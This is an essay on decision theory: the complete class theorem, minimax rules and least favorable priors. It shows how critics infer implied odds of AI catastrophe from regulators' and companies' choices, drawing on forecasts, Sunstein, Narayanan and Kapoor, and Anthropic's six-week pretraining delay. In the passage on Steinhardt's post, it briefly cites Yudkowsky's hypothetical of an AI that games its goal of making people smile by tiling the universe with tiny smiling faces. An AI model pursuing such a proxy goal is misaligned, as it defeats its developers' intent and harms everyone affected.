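The model for this is an American programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One scenario specifies the street corner in Atlanta where a radioactive car bomb explodes, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

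Suppose the underwriters estimate that one kind of AI disaster would happen once in 50 years and cost $500 billion on average, or $10 billion a year. Without the exercise, an analyst who relies on past events would notice 30% of this risk and underestimate the annual loss by $7 billion. That error is measured against the underwriters' figure, which may itself be wrong and can't be checked against a real event. The final estimate also leaves out anything nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that people who speculate systematically may become overconfident about what remains unimagined.

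A decision table needs a loss for each action, so even a good estimate of how bad a disaster would be does not complete it. Some of the stories can help, such as the class Carpenter and colleagues define, in which a different action earlier would have prevented the catastrophe. A new kind of result also adds more than one state. With two actions, going from two possible results to three raises the number of states from four to nine.

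The effect of a missing state on the implied odds depends on how the state changes the comparison between actions. In the original table without a test, the regulator might have overlooked a state in which restriction drives development to a laboratory with no safeguards. The loss there would be 50 for Permit and 200 for Restrict. If this state has a probability of 20%, restricting is best only if the original kind of danger has a probability of at least 48%, instead of 31%. The minimax mixture that seemed to limit the risk to 30.8 would have a risk of about 165 in the overlooked state.

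Now suppose the overlooked state is a disaster with a loss of 500 whatever the regulator does. Restricting still becomes best at the same odds between the original two states. But every rule now has a maximum risk of 500, so every rule is minimax and the criterion is useless. The least favorable prior puts all its probability on the disaster, where the decision makes no difference. Minimax regret avoids this problem because every action has zero regret in that state.

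Even if a critic and a regulator know that their list of states is incomplete, they can still compare the actions on the listed states. Any odds they infer are then conditional on one of those states being true.

### Committees without a shared table

Governments and companies often make these decisions in groups. If the members agree on the losses and disagree only about how the world works, they can list their different models as states. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) works in Wald's framework and uses the complete class theorem to connect admissible models to priors. Disagreement about the losses is harder to deal with.

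Suppose the two members of a committee agree that restricting a benign system has an extra loss of 40. The first puts the chance of danger at 80%, but thinks that permitting a dangerous system has an extra loss of only 5. The second puts the chance at 2% and the extra loss at 900. The first member's expected loss is 4 from permitting and 8 from restricting. The second's is 18 from permitting and 39.2 from restricting, so both want to permit the system.

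If a critic averages the two members' probabilities and losses, the chance of danger is 41% and the extra loss from permitting a dangerous system is 452.5. Permitting then has an expected loss of about 186 and restricting about 24, so restricting looks better on the averages even though both members oppose it. A critic who used only the average losses would conclude from the committee's decision that it put the chance of danger at 8% or less, although one member puts it at 80%.

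Economists usually avoid the difficulty by assuming a single social welfare function, such as the sum of everyone's welfare on a common scale. Manski observes that researchers tend to justify their choice with a mix of guesses about society's values, studies of people's preferences and mathematical convenience. A committee that adopts such a function has one table, and any odds a critic infers from its decisions depend on that function.

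Without one, a version of the theorem still applies. The proof for finitely many states needs only a finite list of numbers for each rule, which can include each member's risk in each state. If the committee can randomise, any rule that no other rule dominates on this longer list has supporting weights. In the example, weights of 0.4 and 0.1 on the first member's dangerous and benign states, and 0.01 and 0.49 on the second's, support permitting the system. These weights combine each member's influence with a probability. They put the odds of danger at 4 to 1 for one member and 1 to 49 for the other, so they justify the committee's choice mathematically without giving the committee a single set of odds.

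## Deciding whether the prior is anyone's belief

Suppose a regulator restricts every system, whatever the safety test finds, and this choice has passed every check. The losses and the list of states are accurate, and the regulator can randomise. The test flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of benign ones, so the priors that support this rule put the chance of danger at 2/3 or more. The regulator says it has no opinion about the chance of danger, but a critic says its policy proves otherwise.

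### The case for a commitment

In this decision, the regulator acts exactly as someone who believed the prior would. If a belief is just a tendency to act in certain ways, as some philosophers hold, the regulator seems to believe the prior.

But such a tendency should show up in other decisions too. Suppose the regulator can win a prize by betting either that the system is dangerous or that a ball drawn from a half-red urn will be red. Anyone who puts the chance of danger at 2/3 or more will bet on danger. A regulator that only wants a guarantee may prefer the urn, and may still prefer it when the other bet is that the system is benign.

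The critic has a better argument if the regulator will say anything about how likely the danger is. Suppose it concedes that the probability is between 10% and 50% but won't be more precise. At 10%, always restricting has an average risk of 37, and restricting only flagged systems has one of 6.4. At 50%, the figures are 25 and 16. Restricting only flagged systems is better at every probability in the range, so the regulator can see that it should switch without picking one. Guarding against the worst probability in the range leads to the same rule. A chooser who rejects every prior that supports its rule therefore has a reason to choose differently.

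In *Complete Class*, the AI researcher Abram Demski (2018) prefers the complete class theorem to Dutch book arguments, because a person may never meet a bookmaker who offers the losing bets, and being willing to bet is not the same as believing. The theorem applies to the decision the person actually faces. If no prior supports the chosen rule, another available rule dominates it, and a critic can show the mistake by pointing to that rule.

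Demski has reservations about the theorem's assumptions. The essay covers only finite problems, and Demski says the case for Bayesian reasoning is weaker in infinite ones. Demski also finds it strange that an argument for probabilities starts by assuming the probability of each observation in each state, and suggests making the test's errors part of the state. The regulator would then have four states: dangerous and flagged, dangerous and unflagged, benign and flagged, and benign and unflagged. Demski similarly proposes treating the coins used for randomising as part of the world, so that the argument need not assume their probabilities.

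Moving the test's errors into the states makes the theorem less restrictive. With four states, the rule of permitting a system only if the test flags it becomes admissible, because a prior can now put all its probability on flagged systems being benign and unflagged ones being dangerous. That rule was dominated in the original table. More generally, the chooser can make almost any rule admissible by adding a state in which that rule does best.

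The theorem also doesn't require people who have probabilities to use them. A regulator could be sure that the chance of danger is 1% and still restrict every system. Its average risk would be 39.7, compared with 1 if it always permitted. No rule dominates its choice, however, because every other rule does worse if the system is dangerous. An observer who inferred the regulator's probability of danger from its policy would overestimate it by at least 65 percentage points.

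### A prior that depends on the test

When a regulator that had no safety test acquires one, its least favorable prior for danger rises from 4/13 to 2/3. The regulator has not yet used the test, so it has learned nothing about the system that should change its belief about whether the system is dangerous. Similarly, the least favorable prior for a failure rate becomes more concentrated around one half when the regulator plans more trials.

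The same problem arises in policy research. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) studies a decision maker who minimises maximum regret and can collect data in two periods. If the second period's data are at least 0.63 times as noisy as the first's, there is exactly one least favorable prior. It puts all its weight on two possible effects of the policy, equal in size and opposite in direction. Their size is a multiple of the noise in the first period's data, so doubling that noise, with everything else scaled in proportion, would double the effects. A person's opinion of a policy should not depend in this way on how noisy a future survey will be.

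The next example shows more clearly how a minimax chooser differs from someone who believes the prior. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the regulator gets its usual safety test or a broken one whose results are meaningless, and the regulator will know which it has. It could solve the decision problem for each test separately, or make one plan for both before the coin lands.

| What the regulator sees | Separate solutions | One plan made before the coin lands |
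|---|---|---|
| Working test, system flagged | Restrict | Restrict |
| Working test, system not flagged | Restrict with chance 4/9 | Permit |
| Broken test | Restrict with chance 10/13 | Restrict with chance 62/65 |
| Highest risk before the coin lands | 25.4 | 21.1 |

A regulator with a working test and an unflagged system should therefore restrict the system 44% of the time or never, depending on whether a coin toss could have given the regulator a different test. Someone with a fixed prior would ignore the coin once it had landed. Under the conditionality principle in statistics, conclusions should depend only on the experiment actually performed. *Statistical Decisions Using Likelihood Information Without Prior Probabilities* (2013) criticises Wald's minimax proposal for violating this principle.

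Supporters of priors can use this example too. The separate solutions have a risk of 25.4 in both states, and the single plan has a risk of 21.1 in both, so a regulator that applies minimax to one problem at a time adopts a dominated policy. That can't happen to someone who uses a single prior with positive weight on both states. A minimax regulator can avoid it by planning its decisions together, but the least favorable prior then depends on which decisions are in the plan. With the coin included, for instance, that prior is 4/13 again.

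### Planning ahead and deciding afresh

A minimax regulator's choice can also depend on when it applies the criterion. If it plans before running its ordinary test, its minimax rule has a risk of 20 in both states.

Now suppose the regulator waits for the result and then applies minimax afresh, without ruling out any prior. Bayes' theorem revises each prior, but after a flag or no flag, the revised probabilities of danger still include every value from 0 to 1, because some prior leads to each one. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* makes the general point that if every state gives the observed data a positive chance, updating every possible prior leaves the chooser with every possible prior, so the chooser has learned nothing. The regulator is back to its original table, without a test, and restricts with chance 10/13 whether or not the system was flagged.

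Deciding afresh has a risk of about 30.8 in both states, so the advance plan dominates it. No single prior supports both fresh choices. Each looks reasonable by itself because a 4/13 chance of danger supports it, but the chance is 4/13 after a flag only if the prior is 1/19, and after no flag only if the prior is 2/3.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain the difference with two games against a bookie. In one, the bookie picks a probability distribution before anyone sees the evidence, and the advance plan is minimax. In the other, the bookie picks after seeing the evidence, and applying minimax afresh is correct. The regulator's situation is more like the first game, because the system is already dangerous or benign before the test and an opponent cannot change that after seeing the result.

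In an example from the statistician Peter Walley, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. Before the first toss, the chance that the second will be heads is one half. After the first toss, whatever the result, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. A person who guards against the worst case would pay 45 cents before the first toss for a ticket that pays a dollar if the second is heads, then sell it for a penny after seeing the first toss.

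Grünwald and Halpern show that the two approaches agree if every observation is possible and the set of distributions is "rectangular". Roughly, this means that if the set allows one probability after a flag and another after no flag, some distribution in the set gives both. The regulator's set fails this condition because it allows 4/13 after either result, but no prior gives 4/13 after both. Grünwald and Halpern also find problems in which the best advance plan is to ignore the evidence.

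A regulator that plans in advance may still regret the plan when the result arrives. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* gives the example of a drug agency that publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug that satisfies it. The paper proposes updating the least favorable prior on the evidence and asking whether it would be reasonable to act on the updated prior. In the regulator's case, the prior of 2/3 becomes 16/17 (about 94%) after a flag and 4/13 (about 31%) after no flag. If 31% seems far too high for a system that has just passed its test, the regulator has a reason to reconsider the plan. The paper adds that the updated prior need not be what the chooser believes.

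It also suggests a compromise, in which the chooser states a probability for each possible set of data but not for each state, and can use any method after seeing the data. A development economist might have a good idea of what studies of cash transfers usually find without being able to state a prior over everything that could be true of the recipients. In the regulator's small table, though, this compromise still reveals the regulator's prior. If the regulator expects a flag with probability 24%, the test's error rates imply that it puts the chance of danger at 20%.

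### One hundred decisions at once

In 1951 Herbert Robbins published an example in which the least favorable prior looks neutral but leads to a rule that few people would want. In each of many separate cases, someone has to decide whether the true value is −1 or 1 after measuring it once with a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The loss is the share of cases the person gets wrong.

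The minimax rule is to judge each case by the sign of its own measurement. Its expected error rate is 0.1587, whatever the true values are. The least favorable prior sets each true value by an independent toss of a fair coin.

Robbins proposed a rival rule that uses all the measurements together:

1. Average the measurements, add 1 and divide by 2. This estimates the share of cases whose true value is 1. If the answer is below 0 or above 1, use 0 or 1 instead.
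2. Judge each case by comparing its measurement with a cutoff of ½ ln((1 − *s*)/*s*), where *s* is the estimated share.

If the average measurement is −0.8, for example, the estimated share is 10% and the cutoff is about 1.10, so a measurement of 0.5 counts as a −1. With 100 cases, the rival's error rate is about 0.004 when all the true values are the same and about 0.163 when they split evenly. Switching from the minimax rule to the rival therefore cuts the expected number of errors from about 16 to 0.4 in the first situation and adds less than half an error in the second.

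The minimax rule gives up this improvement to protect against an opponent who wants to cause errors. Such an opponent sets the true values by independent coin tosses, so that each case provides no information about the others. In nature no opponent sets the true values, and real cases often have causes in common. If 100 AI systems come from the same few laboratories, finding that most of them are benign is some evidence about the next one.

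Grünwald and Halpern point out that minimax is often less pessimistic than people think, because the minimax solution often matches the best choice under a "maximum entropy" prior, roughly the most spread-out one. A prior that treats 100 values as independent fair coin flips is an example, since it makes every possible list of values equally probable. But it also implies a more than 99% chance that between 35 and 65 of the values are 1, and only about one chance in 6 × 10²⁹ that all 100 are the same. Someone could use the minimax rule for its guarantee without being willing to bet on either claim.

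But the rival is inadmissible, because its cutoff depends on the other measurements only through their average, and no prior over the 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists gives a Bayes rule with exactly that cutoff. A Bayesian can still adopt Robbins's idea by using a prior in which every share of 1s is equally probable. The Bayes rule under that prior also uses all the measurements to decide each case, and it is admissible. Robbins's example is therefore an argument against treating the least favorable prior as a belief, but not against using priors.

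### Rationalising a choice and making it

A supporting prior can explain a choice after the event even if it played no part in making it. In the comments on Demski's essay, the user jessicata compares this with Nash bargaining, a method for dividing gains between people. Its result always maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, but the weights are derived from the result afterwards. jessicata calls such weights a rationalisation and says the same criticism applies to Bayesianism. Demski replied, "I basically agree with this criticism".

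DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) develop this objection in *Winning isn't enough*. They accept that if no prior fits a person's behaviour, the person is disposed to follow a dominated strategy. But the theorems behind this claim do not require anyone to write down probabilities and utilities and calculate the best policy, or to use any particular prior. They write that the prior that fits a person's decisions "might have nothing to do with the beliefs you consciously endorse".

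They describe another way to avoid dominated strategies. A person could represent their beliefs by a set of probability distributions, use a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality to identify the permissible plans, and choose among those plans by minimax regret or on moral grounds. An observer could later find a prior that fits the chosen plan, but many other priors would fit it too, and the person would have chosen the plan for other reasons.

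*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) draws the same distinction for Savage's theorem, since the distribution the theorem derives need not match the person's beliefs either. DiGiovanni is concerned with whether an all-things-considered belief about an AI catastrophe should be a single figure such as 40% or a range such as 35% to 45%. A theorem about behaviour cannot settle this, because someone who believes the range still has to choose one policy, and that policy may be consistent with a single figure.

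Critics of imprecise beliefs can reply that if the behaviour is the same in the end, the difference is only psychological. I don't think this reply works as it stands, because

 the two people reason differently about their next decision. Someone who believes 40% carries that figure over to it, whereas someone with a range can make a choice that fits a different figure.

DiGiovanni and Clifton go further and argue that no standard of good performance can determine what people should believe. A good record is little help with AI catastrophes, because nobody can directly observe whether a safety measure prevented one. Guarantees about long-run results assume that people can keep trying, but some mistakes may be permanent. DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that beliefs have to rest partly on principles such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses. One reader objected that people accept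 such principles only because those principles have worked. DiGiovanni and Clifton suspend judgment when their principles don't settle a question, and they admit this may leave them with no idea what to do about the long-term future.

### An objection from frequentist statistics

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt objects that the theorem gives too little help with choosing a rule, because it shows only that every "local optimum" is Bayesian. Bayes rules are like the tops of hills, some of them very low, and Steinhardt would rather be near the top of the highest hill than exactly at the top of a low one. Robbins's rival rule is a good example, because it is inadmissible but many people would prefer it to the admissible rule of judging each case by its sign.

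The comparison with hills is imperfect because the theorem compares rules state by state and does not give each one a single height. Picking the highest therefore requires a further criterion. Steinhardt argues that minimax supplies one and so selects a rule. If that rule turns out to have a supporting prior, we found the prior by using the frequentist method rather than by following the advice to be Bayesian.

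Steinhardt also describes methods that work without a prior. Suppose someone bets on a long series of horse races after seeing how a billion other people have bet. A method related to multiplicative weights guarantees that this person will do almost as well as the best of the billion, whatever the results. If the loss in each race is between 0 and 1, the standard guarantee puts the person's average loss after 1,000 races within about 0.1 of the best bettor's. The guarantee is of little use for a decision made only once.

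Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, replied in the comments that Bayesianism is a background theory, not a set of tools, and that when a frequentist method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. He also doubted that guarantees based on past behaviour would cover an AI that gets people to smile by making them happy, but fills the universe with tiny smiling faces instead once it is powerful enough. Steinhardt suggested letting such a system consult its programmers, with a small penalty for doing so, but called this only a sketch. He also answered that many tools are useful without being a universal standard for reasoning.

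Yudkowsky admitted that he understood the complete class theorem less well than the other arguments for Bayesianism, and said it was probably not central to the disagreement. Still, a Bayesian explanation can sensibly use the supporting prior to describe circumstances in which a rule does well. For example, judging each case by its sign does well if the cases are like independent coin tosses, and a person can find that useful to know even if they doubt that the cases fit this description.

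### Prediction, justification and criticism

People use implicit odds for different purposes, and the objections do not affect them all equally.

If a regulator minimises expected loss with a steady prior, an observer can use its past choices to learn about that prior and predict what it will do next. If such a regulator restricts an untested system, it must put the chance of danger at 4/13 or more, so it will certainly restrict a similar system that a test has flagged. This method fails for a minimax regulator. An observer who saw one restrict untested systems with probability 10/13 would infer a prior of 4/13 and predict that, once it had a test, it would permit every unflagged system, but the regulator would restrict 44% of them. Kuzmics's conclusion that such a chooser acts as if maximising expected utility applies to one decision at a time, so the observer would do better to predict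 from the minimax criterion.

The chooser might instead want to justify a policy by citing a prior that supports it. When the theorem applies, every admissible rule has such a prior, so citing one doesn't justify the policy unless the chooser can also defend the prior. By itself, a supporting prior with positive weight on every state shows only that no available rule dominates the policy.

A minimax regulator can instead justify its choice by saying that its risk will not exceed 20 in either state. This justification does not require a prior, but the regulator should be open about the extra average risk it may be accepting. If the chance of danger is really 10%, restricting only flagged systems would have an average risk of 6.4, which is 13.6 lower than under the minimax rule. The regulator has to explain why the guarantee is worth that much extra risk when it cannot say how probable danger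 is.

Criticism is the most defensible use of the prior, provided the critic states it conditionally. A critic can tell a regulator that restricts every system, "If you think the chance of danger is below 2/3, another rule is better by your own standards." This does not attribute a belief to the regulator, and it is equally fair whether the regulator has a precise probability, a range or only an upper limit.

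The regulator can defend itself by saying that it excludes no probability, but few people know so little about anything they regulate. A regulator that would reject a 2/3 chance of danger from a pocket calculator evidently excludes some priors for some systems, and the critic can reasonably ask which it excludes for this one. If it excludes only probabilities outside the range from 50% to 80%, some of the remaining probabilities favour restricting every system and others favour restricting only flagged ones, so the critic's odds give the regulator no reason to change its policy.

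## Auditing arguments about AI risk that state no probability

Arguments about AI policy rarely include a table of losses, so a critic who wants to infer odds from such an argument has to supply the table. The critic first needs to know what the argument is.

### Whether a government may rely on the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments relying on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, and they think companies may find them helpful. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that in a liberal democracy it should not base such limits on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it restricted open releases of AI models, for example, it would have to justify that sacrifice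 to the people who benefit from them.

An insurer can justify a probability with records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can justify one for a huge asteroid impact with physics and data on thousands of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable support for a probability of extinction from AI. Nothing like it has happened before, and no reliable theory covers technological progress and how governments will respond to it, so forecasters have only their own judgment to rely on.

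A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimate of extinction risk is accurate. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. They also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, partly because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. Because high estimates are used to justify restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the people who want those restrictions.

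Their main evidence of disagreement is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

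Defenders of forecasting reply that calling a risk "negligible" is also a claim about probability, and that people interpret such words very differently. Governments also have to plan for events with no clear precedent, such as nuclear escalation, and changes in a forecast can be informative even if its level is doubtful. On the website Metaculus, the forecast probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% two weeks before the February 2022 invasion, while some commentators were still saying it would not happen.

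The Ukraine example is a weak reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because they accept that forecasting works for geopolitical events. But the defenders also ask what range of estimates a policy must fit to be acceptable, and how much a restriction would raise or lower the danger. A table can help answer both questions.

### Forecasts since 2022

Newer forecasts are higher, but they use a much lower threshold than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports on catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the world's population.

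| Forecasters | Event by 2100 | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Catastrophe caused by AI | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | Catastrophe caused by AI | 12.3% |

The AI models' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, which is some reason to take these figures seriously. However, if detecting a tendency to overestimate rare events takes a hundred million forecasts, a benchmark of ordinary questions will not detect one in an AI model either.

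The more useful figures for policy come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which asked the same expert panel to imagine different rates of progress. The median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. A decision about slowing AI down depends on a difference like this one rather than the overall level of risk. But the 8-point gap is not an estimate of what any policy would achieve, because progress could be slow for reasons unrelated to policy.

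A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related problem. We can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody intervenes, but there is no such baseline for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a good product.

### The odds behind a policy they would accept

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development. They want governments to choose policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the danger is negligible. In an example with invented losses, a government can do nothing, prepare for accidents and misuse, or restrict development. In the dangerous state, unrestricted development leads to a catastrophe.

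| Action | Loss if dangerous | Loss if benign |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 5 |
| Prepare | 80 | 0 |
| Restrict | 10 | 40 |

Preparing dominates doing nothing, so a government can prefer it without any view about the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for this kind of policy, and a critic would be wrong to infer odds from that preference.

Preparing has a lower average loss than restricting only if the chance of danger is at most 4/11, or about 36%, because its loss is 70 higher in the dangerous state and 40 lower in the benign one. If the losses in the dangerous state are ten times as large, the limit falls to 5.4%, and if they are a hundred times as large, it falls to 0.57%. With the limit at 0.57%, someone who adopted the superforecasters' 0.38% as the chance of danger would prepare, while someone who adopted the AI experts' 3% would restrict.

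The essay makes a similar calculation, arguing that with billions of lives at stake, the expected loss from even a 1% risk would have drastic policy implications, possibly including a halt to AI development. A person who minimised expected loss, accepted those stakes and still opposed such measures would have to put the risk below 1% or doubt that the measures would work.

Narayanan and Kapoor do doubt it, saying that restrictions are likely to increase the danger. If that is certain, so that Restrict's loss in the dangerous state is 100 instead of 10, preparing dominates restricting and every probability of danger supports preparing. If a restriction is equally likely to help or to backfire in this way when there is danger, preparing is best when the chance of danger is below about 62%. Their position therefore depends more on a claim about what restrictions would do than on a low probability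 of danger. Another reader objected that people who distrust forecasts of AI risk should not be confident that restrictions would increase it either. The objection seems fair, since the effect of a restriction is as hard to predict from past cases as the danger itself.

None of this refutes the argument about legitimacy. The 36% figure determines when preparing has the lower expected loss, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor ask which reasons a government may use to justify coercion. They could accept the figure and still say that a government may not impose restrictions until it can defend a higher one in public.

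We can write that principle into the table in two ways. One is to remove Restrict from the available actions until someone justifies it. Preparing is then the best remaining action at every probability, so choosing it implies no odds. The other is to count coercion without a public justification as a harm. For example, adding 30 to Restrict's loss in both states raises the limit from 36% to about 64%. A critic who uses the original table assumes that neither change is appropriate. That is a moral assumption, which the complete class theorem neither supports nor undermines.

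The critic can still reply on moral grounds that people whom an unrestricted technology might kill can also ask their government for a justification, and that "we could not defend a number" may not satisfy them. Whether governments need stronger reasons to restrict a technology than to permit it is a question of political philosophy, and knowing the odds would not answer it.

### Sunstein on the worst case

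Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether regulators should use minimax, which he calls maximin, when they can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein thinks AI may be an example.

His starting point is the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made most sense under three conditions:

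- The chooser cannot assign probabilities, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because regulators who can dismiss some threats as unrealistic can assign at least some probabilities. A regulator that leaves a threat off its list of states has made such a judgment, even if it never gives a number.

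Sunstein considers four objections, starting with the weakest. The first is that the argument is trivial, because people should obviously avoid a possible catastrophe if they lose almost nothing by doing so. Real precautions often require large sacrifices. Eliminating the worst outcomes of AI, for instance, would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and money.

In the regulator's two-action table, Rawls's second condition determines how many priors support caution. Suppose that permitting has a loss of 100 if the system is dangerous and 0 if it is benign, restricting has a loss of 10 if it is dangerous, and the regulator cannot randomise. Restricting is then minimax whether its loss in the benign state is 1 or 90. If that loss is 1, any chance of danger above about 1.1% supports restricting, so people with very different beliefs can agree on it. If it is 90, only a chance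 of at least 50% does. A cautious choice therefore implies less about a person's odds when the case fits Rawls's conditions better.

One of Sunstein's examples lies at the other extreme. Compared with a ban, allowing a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Minimax favours the ban. If those are the only two outcomes, the ban minimises expected loss only for someone who puts the chance of the bad one at 99.5% or more. Sunstein would consider rejecting minimax here without using a probability, because a loss of $10 million may not matter much.

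The second objection is that minimax requires infinite aversion to risk, since a chooser who follows it would give up enormous gains to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes the chooser knows the chance is one in a million, which Knightian uncertainty rules out.

The third objection is that such uncertainty does not exist, because people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein accepts that choices reveal subjective probabilities, and says one could infer them from his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strangers. But the dogs still do not know the true chances, and neither do regulators. Sunstein concedes more than he has to, because even when the losses are known, a choice usually implies only a range of probabilities, and sometimes none.

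Sunstein takes most seriously the last objection, that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often give a probability range, such as "above 1% but below 5%". He agrees that it is rare, but thinks we face some cases of it now. He concludes that minimax makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and caution does not require giving up too much. He offers no rule for the hardest cases, though he considers strong protective measures reasonable if a catastrophe is possible and waiting for more information would be imprudent.

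Some criteria fall between optimism and pessimism. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, calls minimax a "blunt tool" when precautions are expensive, and describes a family of rules that take a weighted average of each option's best and worst cases. With the regulator's original losses and no safety test, Permit scores 100*α* and Restrict scores 40*α* + 10(1 − *α*), where *α* is the weight on the worst case. Restrict has the lower score, and so is better, when *α* is above 1/7, or about 14%. The worst case is the dangerous state for Permit but the benign state for Restrict, so *α* is not the probability of either state, and a critic would be wrong to read the threshold as a 14% chance of danger.

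### Break-even thresholds and supporting intervals

When regulators know the range of possible costs and benefits, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis. In one example, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulator should go ahead, even if nobody can say which figures in that range are more probable. In another, some uses of AI cost society $500 million and bring benefits between $600 million and $500 billion, so a ban would be a mistake.

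In both examples one option is better in every state, so every prior supports the recommendation. Break-even analysis is more informative when the ranges overlap. Suppose the regulation still costs $100 million, but it either prevents a loss of $5 billion or achieves nothing. It breaks even if the chance of preventing the loss is 2%, so the supporting interval runs from 2% to 100%.

A regulator who knows only that the chance is between 1% and 5% cannot settle the matter by break-even analysis, because some of those probabilities favour the regulation and others do not. If the regulation cost $25 million, the threshold would be 0.5% and the regulator could go ahead. If it cost $500 million, the threshold would be 10% and the regulator could drop the regulation. Break-even analysis therefore works without a precise probability when the threshold lies outside the range the regulator considers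 possible. It fails, as Sunstein says, when costs and benefits could both be anything from zero to $900 billion and nobody can narrow down the odds.

With more than two options, each option has a threshold against every alternative. Suppose the $100 million regulation would prevent only $3 billion of the $5 billion loss, and a stricter one would cost $400 million and prevent all of it. The weaker regulation beats doing nothing if the chance of the loss is above 3.3%, and it beats the stricter one if the chance is below 15%. Choosing the weaker regulation therefore implies a chance between 3.3% and 15%, and a critic who calculated only the first threshold would miss the upper limit.

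The two thresholds can also cross, as they did for License. If the weaker regulation would prevent only $1 billion of the loss, the chance of the loss must be above 10% for it to beat doing nothing and below 7.5% for it to beat the stricter regulation, so it is not the best choice at any probability.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's capabilities should improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

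Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models, according to the announcement of the delay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It planned to use the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary.

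The announcement gives no probability of disaster, though a critic might say that the delay implies a high one. A table with one dangerous state and one benign state would misrepresent Amodei's view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices change the danger. Each state in the table therefore has to specify what would happen under every action.

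Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster has a loss of 100, the six-week delay has a loss of 10, and a pause lasting years has a loss of 40. In the last state, no disaster happens whatever the company does.

| State | Proceed | Delay six weeks | Pause for years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of extra work would prevent a disaster | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Only a long pause would prevent a disaster | 100 | 110 | 40 |
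| A long pause would cause a disaster | 0 | 10 | 140 |
| No disaster | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The third state reflects one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a full pause, that an authoritarian country might build advanced AI first. We can leave out disasters that would happen under all three actions, because they do not affect the comparison.

Let *s*, *l* and *r* be the probabilities of the first three states. The average losses are 100(*s* + *l*) for proceeding, 10 + 100*l* for the six-week delay and 40 + 100*r* for the long pause. The delay is best if *s* is at least 10% and *l* − *r* is at most 30%, which means that six weeks of work reduces the chance of a disaster by at least 10 percentage points and a long pause reduces it by at most another 30.

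| Loss from a disaster | Least that six weeks must reduce the chance | Most that a long pause could reduce it further |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 30 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |

With the larger loss, the delay could make sense for someone who thought it had only a one in a thousand chance of preventing a disaster. The upper limit is now harder to meet than the lower one. With stakes that high, choosing six weeks over several years implies a belief that the longer pause would make very little further difference, or would cause about as many disasters as it prevented.

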